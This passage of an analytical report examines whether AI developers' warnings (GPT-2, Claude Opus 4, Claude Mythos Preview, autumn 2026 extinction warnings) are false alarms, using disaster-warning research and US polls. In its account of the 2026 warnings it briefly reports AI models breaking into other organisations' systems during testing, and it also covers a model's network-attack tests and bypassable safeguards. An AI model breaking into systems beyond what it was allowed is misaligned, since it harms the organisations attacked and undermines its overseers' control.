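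The labels and colours made students more cautious. Students took shelter from 37% of storms when shown watches and warnings and 36% when shown colours, but only 26% when shown percentages. An official who cared only about getting people into shelters might therefore prefer the labels. But students who saw percentages made better decisions given the costs, and students who saw colours trusted the forecasts least. Gulacsik and colleagues suggest that the colours led students to expect more tornadoes than came. If so, a graded scale can increase compliance at first but make later false alarms more damaging, because people hear a stronger claim than the forecaster meant to make.

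People may not even agree on the order of the levels. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a study in which 57.8% of participants ranked the colours of the former US terrorist threat scale differently from the official order. In the tornado experiment, printing the range of probabilities beside each colour reduced overestimation but did not remove it. Some AI developers also use a graded system, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities.

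### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

In January 2018, phones in Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". There was no missile, but nearly 40 minutes passed before a second mobile alert corrected the error, according to Insurance Journal's *California Earthquake False Alarm Offers a Lesson for Crisis Communicators* (2023). Researchers at UC Irvine (2019) analysed more than a million tweets and found that many people remained afraid and anxious for days after officials corrected the mistake.

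A quick correction can at least tell people that they are out of danger. The researchers who studied messages after California's false earthquake alert concluded that this is what people most need to hear, so that they can return to normal. Insurance Journal reports that the US Geological Survey has written such messages in advance. But telling people they are safe now does not necessarily make them more likely to act on the next alert.

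There is little evidence that explaining a false alarm keeps people complying with later warnings. The briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* says that later response usually does not fall if the public understands why an alarm was false, but it reports no test of this. LeClerc cites research on driver warning systems in which people tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. But drivers can often see what set off the sensor, whereas residents usually have to rely on the forecaster's explanation of what went wrong.

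In a second study, with 118 students, Bolton and Katok told some of them in advance that the advice came from comparing the cost of protection with the average loss. The explanation did not significantly increase the share of correct decisions. Each wrong forecast reduced compliance, and the explanation made that drop smaller by roughly two fifths, while stating the probability made it smaller by about two thirds. Giving students both worked no better than giving them the probability alone.

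People may also be more likely to believe an explanation given before a false alarm than one given afterward, when the warner has a mistake to excuse. Researchers could test the effect of explanations directly by explaining a false alarm to some households in a warned area but not to others, then comparing what they did at the next warning. When AI developers publish test results with a warning, people can check later explanations against the evidence the developers had at the time.

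## AI developers' warnings that critics call false alarms

Warnings from AI developers are rarely as easy to check as tornado warnings. The table lists six, two of them from individual researchers, and only one of the six includes a probability.

| Warning | Feared event | Probability | Date | Accompanying action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | None | None | Withheld the full model for nine months |
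| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with building weapons of mass destruction | None | None | Released the model with extra safeguards |
| Anthropic on Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Severe harm from cyberattacks | None | None | Gave access only to selected organisations |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, September 2026 | AI agents take over the internet | None ("might") | Six months to a year | Called on the industry to slow down |
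| Jacob Coxon, former Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | None ("could") | By the end of the decade | Resigned |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher, autumn 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10% | About ten years | Stayed at the company |

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, often convincingly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version, because people could use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company called this an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could copy the model, and hoped that withholding the full version would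 give people time to discuss what such systems might do.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the reaction to OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, not from the announcement itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributed those words to OpenAI. Many people therefore remember a firmer warning than the company gave.

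People disagreed at once about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on the decision, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release but did not claim to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

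OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the next was about a quarter. A half-size version followed in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In one test, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better samples. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* adds that outside researchers had adapted the model to write extremist propaganda. But the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full model.

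That finding is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, because the public had used only the smaller versions when OpenAI reported it. But anyone could download the full model after November, so withholding it cannot explain a lack of harm from then on. The Decoder concludes that the feared harms never happened. It also quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that the staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

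A defender can reply that OpenAI was warning about where language models were heading, and that GPT-2 was only an early example. OpenAI supports this reading by writing in the announcement that its concerns might grow over time. Someone who took the warning to be about GPT-2 will probably call it a false alarm, but a warning about language models in general has no date by which it can be judged.

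### Claude Opus 4, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Opus 4, might need stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3. The company's safety policy requires these protections unless it can establish that a model is well below certain danger thresholds, one of which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections. It applied them anyway and said it might remove them if further tests cleared the model. It released Opus 4 to the public, using software to screen conversations for weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model.

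*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on an online forum, recounts a TIME article which reported that Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The post accuses Anthropic of retreating from its promises and doing too little about safety. Other critics later accused the company of raising too much alarm.

It is hard to see what could make this warning a false alarm. If nobody ever builds a weapon with the model's help, that may be because the safeguards worked or because the model could never have helped. If tests showed that Opus 4 had been harmless, Anthropic would have been more cautious than necessary, but its statement that it did not know would still have been true.

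Later events do little to settle whether the warning about Opus 4 was a false alarm. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These attempts suggest that some people would misuse such a model if they could, but they don't suggest that Opus 4 would have given them much help.

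### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could write programs to exploit them. The company expected others to have similar models soon and wrote that the fallout "could be severe". It gave about 50 organisations access, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair important software first. It also said that it wanted to release such models widely once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous outputs.

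The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to discuss the risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and called it appropriate. In *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, the lawyer and former judge Katherine Forrest (2026) wrote that the model's arrival was reason enough to stop talking about "AI hype". Any damage the GPT-2 dispute had done to developers' credibility did not prevent senior officials from responding quickly.

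Experts were more divided. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus argued that the tests were easier than real attacks because a layer of protection was switched off. He added that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played". In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport also saw steady progress, citing the model's score of 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Anthropic's previous best.

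*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Bruce Schneier and David Lie, 2026) treated the decision to hold back Claude Mythos as "evidence of seriousness", but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" and could not tell how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Schneier was harsher in a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, saying that many smaller models were just as capable. The software developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time.

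Outside tests soon answered some of these doubts. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten.

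Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes between exploiting known flaws and finding flaws, two skills that the debate had conflated. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but companies were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", though this does not rule out that parts of the announcement were overstated.

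On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Fable 5 automatically routes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Marcus considered the release proof that he had been right. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that the world had not ended and that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" to a model it had recently called too dangerous to release.

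Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to do this, so the release does not contradict the warning. The disagreement is about whether the safeguards work. If people can easily bypass them, Anthropic either gave the public a dangerous model or exaggerated the danger. Others shared Marcus's doubts. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies warned that users could bypass the safeguards. In mid-June, after these warnings, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down both models. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In September the least restricted version was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures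 and safeguards* (2026).

Repairs may also have prevented some attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that verifying and fixing them had become slower than finding them. As with the year 2000 computer problem, a spring with few attacks could mean that the danger was small or that people had reduced it in time.

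Later events can also reverse a verdict of "false alarm". If AI-assisted attacks rose sharply some months after a quiet spring, someone who had dismissed Anthropic's April warning might decide that the company had been right about the spread of such abilities. Someone else might object that the attackers had used other models and that Mythos had little to do with the rise.

### The extinction warnings of autumn 2026

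On 12 September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. ABC News reports that a few days earlier two former Anthropic safety researchers had said they feared for humanity's survival. Coxon wrote in a resignation post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. Hubinger then gave his estimate of 10%.

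The warnings followed several incidents over the summer. OpenAI reported that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Days later, in July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during testing. Observers pointed out that people had switched off some safeguards beforehand.

Amodei's is the easiest of the autumn's warnings to check, because it specifies an event and a period ending in September 2027. But it is also conditional, so if companies slow down and nothing happens, his supporters can say the precautions worked and his critics can say there was never any danger.

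Even if Hubinger's 10% estimate is exactly right, his warning will probably look false in ten years, and if it comes true, nobody will be alive to record it. Any false alarm ratio (FAR) that survivors calculate for expired extinction warnings will therefore be 100%, however good the forecasters were.

Commentators disagreed about what the researchers were doing. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) argued that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, because a technology able to end civilisation must also be able to do routine office work such as email. He compared the autumn's alarm with an open letter of March 2023, in which AI researchers and executives called for a pause in development. Hundreds of billions of dollars of investment had followed that letter.

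### The cry-wolf charge

Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, made the charge in the language of the fable. Marcus had made a similar one in June, when he traced the Mythos announcement back to GPT-2. Their argument has three premises:

1. Earlier warnings from AI developers failed.
2. The new warning comes from the same source.
3. If a source's earlier warnings failed, its next one deserves less weight.

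It follows that the new warning deserves less weight.

Marcus supports the second premise by noting that three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later moved to Anthropic. He thinks they have spent seven years repeating one routine: "Scare, hype, release." Ten days after the Mythos announcement, a commenter on Schneier's website also compared it to the claim about GPT-2 and called it marketing hype.

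Jones uses a longer and looser history, which includes Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's prediction that people would soon walk on Mars. These were hopeful predictions by other people, so they may show that technology leaders exaggerate, but they don't show that AI developers' warnings are wrong. Jones also says that none of the dangers has happened, although several of the warnings gave no date or gave one that has not yet passed. He still thinks that AI-made biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure are serious risks, and that exaggeration makes it harder for people to take them seriously.

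Marcus and Jones also suspect a motive, as critics of the World Health Organization did after the 2009 pandemic. Both say the companies stand to gain from investors, and Jones adds that strict regulation could hurt their smaller rivals.

### Did the earlier warnings fail?

The developers' most common defence is that caution under uncertainty is not a forecast. OpenAI said it was unsure, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it did not know. If neither predicted a disaster, the absence of one does not prove either wrong. This is an objection to the first premise, and it largely succeeds in these two cases. As in the flood example, an apparent false alarm should count much less against a cautious claim than against a confident one. People who remember OpenAI as having declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" are judging it as if it had made a confident claim.

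However, a company that defends its record this way has little record left to cite, because a statement that could not have turned out wrong cannot count as a success either. The defence also covers less of what developers said in 2026. Anthropic wrote in April that similar abilities would soon spread, which is a prediction, though a vague one. Amodei gave a time period and Hubinger gave a number. If these warnings appear to fail, nobody will be able to defend them as mere admissions of ignorance.

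### Is it the same source?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the second premise and the suspicion that companies invented the danger to make money. He points out that many researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for the methods behind modern AI, now warn the public. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he is not worried.

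Alexander also reports that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In 2013, when Amodei was not working in the technology industry, he took part in a long debate about the risk of AI destroying humanity. In a 2017 interview, while he was an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped that competing AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the fear began as a sales technique. Some people who share the fear have also taken personal risks to voice it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. In the evacuation game, an order is more believable when the authority loses more by giving it, and Kokotajlo's warning is more believable for the same reason. This reasoning applies less clearly to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The company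 gave up sales, but Marcus says its valuation rose sharply afterwards.

Alexander's evidence is better support for the sincerity of the warnings than for their accuracy. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 may be sincere and still expect disaster too readily. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as "anxious to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the work was too dangerous to release. If a person would give much the same warning whatever the latest model could do, listeners learn little about that model from it, just as they learn little from the warning of someone who profits from alarm.

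The reply is also stronger for general claims about AI than for claims about a particular unreleased model. Unaffiliated researchers can judge the general case that advanced AI might escape human control, but they could not have known what Mythos Preview could do before Anthropic let others test it. When the company is the only source, as it often is for unreleased models, its record matters more.

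### Can outsiders check the new warning?

A warner's poor record is most useful to listeners who have no other evidence. In the chemical-plant experiment, students rarely ignored an alarm if they could check it. The Decoder applies similar reasoning to Mythos, arguing that the evidence in 2026 differs from the evidence in 2019. It accepts that the earlier warnings may have failed and that the source is the same, but says listeners no longer have to rely on the source's word.

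In 2019 OpenAI offered hand-picked samples of text and a list of ways people might misuse them. In 2026 Anthropic named specific flaws that the programs' maintainers had repaired, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had been mostly rubbish until about a month earlier, when "the world switched". Willison, whom The Decoder also quotes, accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but expected the caution to be justified this time.

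The AI Security Institute's tests made this reply stronger than it was in April, when Schneier could fairly say that outsiders had seen only the highlights. The tests show that Mythos could attack a weakly defended network without human help, but not that releasing it to everyone would have caused severe harm. That also depends on who would have used it and how quickly defenders would have responded. A listener can therefore accept Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities and still doubt its claims about the consequences of release.

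There is much less evidence for the autumn warnings. Investigators can examine the July break-ins, which suggest that models sometimes go beyond their instructions. But no test can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, and Jones complains that neither Coxon nor Hubinger offered evidence of how it would happen. On that question, listeners have to rely much more on the judgement of the people giving the warning, so an apparent record of false alarms could damage the credibility of these warnings more than it damaged that of the Mythos warning.

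## What surveys and experiments show about the reception of AI warnings

If the public has grown tired of AI developers' warnings, opinion polls might show that people worry less about AI than they did a few years ago, trust the companies' leaders less, or have lost interest in precautions such as safety rules. Polls might also show that people hold the same opinions but pay less attention to each new warning. Most of the polls are American, and Our World in Data points out that few sources track opinion about AI over many years.

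### Concern about extinction since 2023

The polling firm YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It put the question to a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). In the table, the figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, the two for 2025 come from an article by YouGov, and the last comes from YouGov (2026).

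| Survey | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The smaller surveys have a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The fall is consistent with an audience tired of warnings, but concern has since risen by nine points, almost to its April 2023 level.

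The first figure may have been unusually high because YouGov took that survey within weeks of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the letter raised concern only for a while, some of the later fall could be people forgetting about the danger without deciding that the warning was false.

Pew Research Center (2026) asks more broadly whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. By contrast, Gallup reports that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

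The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, which asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, or 73% in all. The 28-point difference from YouGov's 45% in April can't be attributed to the autumn's warnings, because the two polls used different wording and answer options. YouGov asked whether AI "will cause" the end of the human race, which someone can doubt while still believing that AI "could potentially threaten" survival. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

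Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The Mythos announcement, the July break-ins and the first extinction warnings of the autumn all came between the March and September polls. Either they had little effect on what people expected from AI in daily life, or their effects cancelled out.

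Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five 2026 surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, each with 1,320 to 3,488 respondents. In every survey, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, where many people chose a middle option, 9% gave the positive answer, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March poll.

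Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly unrepresentative. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, so the levels in the table above may be wrong. The changes over time are more reliable, because a steady bias would affect every year equally. But the bias can shift if different kinds of people volunteer for the panel.

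### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all. Since 74% had little or no trust in these leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have been both distrustful and concerned. That overlap is evidence against the idea that distrust of the warner makes people dismiss the danger.

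In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) took a Politico poll from the same month as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' claims about the danger. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two thirds of respondents in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk. But people can believe AI is dangerous without trusting AI leaders. They may have heard about the danger from researchers outside the companies, or read about the July break-ins. They may also fear AI because they think its makers are reckless. In that case distrust adds to their concern, much as distrust of forecasts that had missed extreme seasons was associated with higher offers in the British experiment.

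Quinnipiac asked about trust in general, so its results don't show whether people believe company leaders who warn of danger. One person might believe a chief executive who calls a product dangerous, because the admission could reduce sales, but doubt the same executive's assurance that the product is safe. Another might take the warning for an advertisement. Both could truthfully report little trust in AI companies. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans about the technology, 32% brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included developers' profit motives and their openness about what their systems can do. So at least some of the public is familiar with the suspicion behind the cry-wolf charge, though these interviews don't show how many people apply it to warnings.

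The evidence that trust has fallen comes from a different question, which is whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup reports a decline in the share who do, and Semafor gives the 2026 figure as 27%. Those businesses include any bank or shop that uses a chatbot, so a customer may lose trust in businesses' use of AI after a bad experience with one, without having heard any developer's warning.

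### Support for precautions

Large majorities of Americans support precautions on AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted the government to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more.

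High public alarm about AI in one year doesn't rule out a fall from an even higher level, and separate polls are hard to combine into a trend because their wording differs. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre. The figure was 59% in a January Fox News poll, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, but when it asked a similar question about three weeks later, the figure was 71% among Democrats and lower among Republicans and independents. Comparing only the early May and October polls would suggest that alarm had fallen by seven points, while comparing only January and October would suggest that it had grown by five.

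Supporting AI regulation in a survey requires no sacrifice, unlike leaving home ahead of a hurricane. Most people have no comparable action to take against a dangerous AI system, except perhaps voting on the issue.

Few voters who expect AI to cause human extinction seem to treat it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. They were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it there.

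That pattern could come from warning fatigue or a false alarm effect, but it has simpler explanations. A voter may think that no politician can do anything about extinction, or that this month's rent is more urgent than a disaster with no date. A single poll also can't show whether voters used to pay more attention.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

An experiment can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news, which a poll can't do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used one to test a common complaint, described in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, participants who encountered accounts of AI as an existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned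 about current harms.

The polls fit that result. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 81% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes and 76% about AI replacing human jobs, compared with 45% about extinction. The review adds that the experiment measured only individuals' concern, so it doesn't show whether talk of extinction diverts regulators or research money from present harms.

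Hoes and Gilardi found that the accounts affected concern about catastrophe, which suggests that the public has not stopped listening altogether. The cry-wolf hypothesis could still be partly right, because earlier warnings may have weakened people's reactions without eliminating them. Measuring any such weakening would require a similar group of people who had never heard those warnings.

Other experiments vary how the message describes the danger. The website Clearer Thinking showed 200 randomly chosen participants a one-sentence definition of each of 16 concerns about AI. Another 203 saw the same definitions with longer descriptions and examples. Both groups then rated their concern on a five-point scale. This design can show whether detail makes a danger more worrying. Because the source doesn't vary, it can't show whether people discount a company's warning more than the same warning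 from a university or a government. It also can't show how a record of failed predictions affects people's responses, which would require telling only some participants about the failures.

### Why rising concern does not refute a false alarm effect

YouGov's figure for concern about extinction rose from 36% in late 2024 to 45% in April 2026, but that rise does not show whether apparent false alarms reduced concern. The figure would be 45% if more capable AI systems and news about them raised concern by nine points and apparent false alarms had no effect. It would also be 45% if the same developments raised concern by 17 points and apparent false alarms reduced it by eight. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how concerned Americans would have been without the earlier warnings, and no group of Americans lived through those years without them. Dow and Cutter had the same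 problem with the two evacuations in South Carolina.

Concern was under strong upward pressure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which led to more worry about extinction. The timing of Pew's figures fits this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and nearly all of the increase in Pew's series came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. More recently, people have also had job losses, deepfakes and the July break-ins to worry about.

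A warning can raise concern at first and damage the warner's credibility only later, once people decide it was false. Quinnipiac released its survey on 30 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's warning about AI agents, which was too soon for anyone to call that warning a false alarm. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same week as a series of warnings. Polls taken so soon after a warning probably measure its immediate effect at its strongest. They can measure the delayed effect only for older cases such as GPT-2, which many respondents may never have heard of. People who live under tornado warnings barely notice their county's record of false alarms, so it would be surprising if the public kept careful track of AI announcements.

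Survey answer options are also coarse. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity, and several apparent false alarms lower her estimate to 5%. She may say she is "somewhat concerned" both times, because a 5% chance of extinction is still dreadful. The poll would then show no change even though her estimate had halved. In the flood example, a smaller loss of belief was enough to stop a resident from carrying her furniture upstairs.

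Averages can also hide diverging trends. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups had access to much the same warnings and saw the same predictions fail or remain open, so a false alarm effect that worked equally on everyone could not have produced this split by itself. Politics probably explains more of it, with people taking their view of AI from leaders and media they already trust. But a false alarm effect among conservatives could still have cancelled out a rise like the one among liberals.

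The trends rule out an extreme version of the cry-wolf hypothesis, in which the public has heard so many failed warnings that nothing about AI alarms it any more. They are compatible with a small or moderate false alarm effect, or with none.

### Officials, journalists and engineers

A national poll of a thousand people includes hardly any senior officials or technology journalists, whose reactions may matter more than the average voter's. An official can order an investigation or restrict a product. An editor tired of warnings can leave the next one out of the news, and people who would have believed it may never see it. Officials and journalists also follow AI announcements much more closely than most voters do, so they are more likely to remember GPT-2 and doubt the next warning because of it. Marcus and other critics who made the cry-wolf charge also follow the industry closely.

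Some evidence suggests that people who know AI well still worry about it. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. However, respondents rated their own knowledge, and people who already fear AI may read more about it.

In a survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 51% were not. Among all Americans, the figures were 41% and 45%. The groups differed mainly because fewer technology workers were undecided. The technology group includes anyone who has worked in sales or support at a software company, so it is much broader than AI engineers alone.

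The best evidence of how officials respond to AI warnings is how quickly Bessent and Powell responded to the Mythos announcement. They could question the company and their own experts, so they had less need than the public to judge the warning by the company's track record.

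## Which findings carry over to AI warnings

Polls cannot show how people would have responded to today's AI warnings if they had never heard the earlier ones. Research on tornadoes, floods and epidemics offers indirect evidence, but each finding depended on conditions that AI warnings may not share. For example, people who take shelter from a tornado that never arrives can feel relieved only if they learn that the danger has passed.

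The table lists eight findings and the main condition each depends on. The last column gives a judgment of how likely each finding is to hold for AI warnings, regardless of how well established it is in the original research.

| Finding | Condition it rests on | Do AI warnings meet it? | Confidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's impression of how often warnings fail differs from the record | People rely on memory, news and conversation instead of a published score | Yes | High |
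| A confident claim loses more credibility than a hedged one when nothing happens | Listeners remember how confident the claim was | Partly, because retellings drop the hedges | Fairly high |
| Doubts about honesty work differently from doubts about competence | Listeners can think of a motive for a false warning | Yes, more clearly than for weather | High |
| People check an alarm they distrust if they can | Checking is possible and fairly cheap | Sometimes for a model's abilities, hardly at all for extinction | Moderate |
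| A run of false alarms cut offers for protection by about 8% | A fixed hazard, prompt outcomes and a forecaster with nothing to gain | No | Low for the size, moderate for the direction |
| Places with a higher FAR have more tornado deaths | Many finished warnings, and protection that each household can take in minutes | No | Low |
| People feel relief and gratitude after a false alarm | A short fright with a clear end | Rarely | Low |
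| Missed events make people pay more for protection | People see the harm and conclude that the warner understated the danger | Only after a visible disaster that people trace to AI | Moderate |

### Memory, confidence and motive

Residents of the southeastern United States had almost no idea of their county's FAR for tornado warnings, and people judging AI warnings have even less information. No agency keeps an official record of whether developers' danger claims come true, and most of the claims give no date by which anyone could check them. People could therefore think the claims more accurate than they are, or less. The residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, whereas people who remember OpenAI declaring GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" remember a stronger failed warning than the one OpenAI gave.

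Hedging a claim has the same advantage for a computer program as for a flood, because the advantage comes from arithmetic. Some direct evidence also shows that people give credit for hedging. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf: Warning about societal risks can be reputationally risky*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, participants read about a warner whose predicted harm never came. Participants found the warner more trustworthy and less to blame if the warning had stated how likely the harm was.

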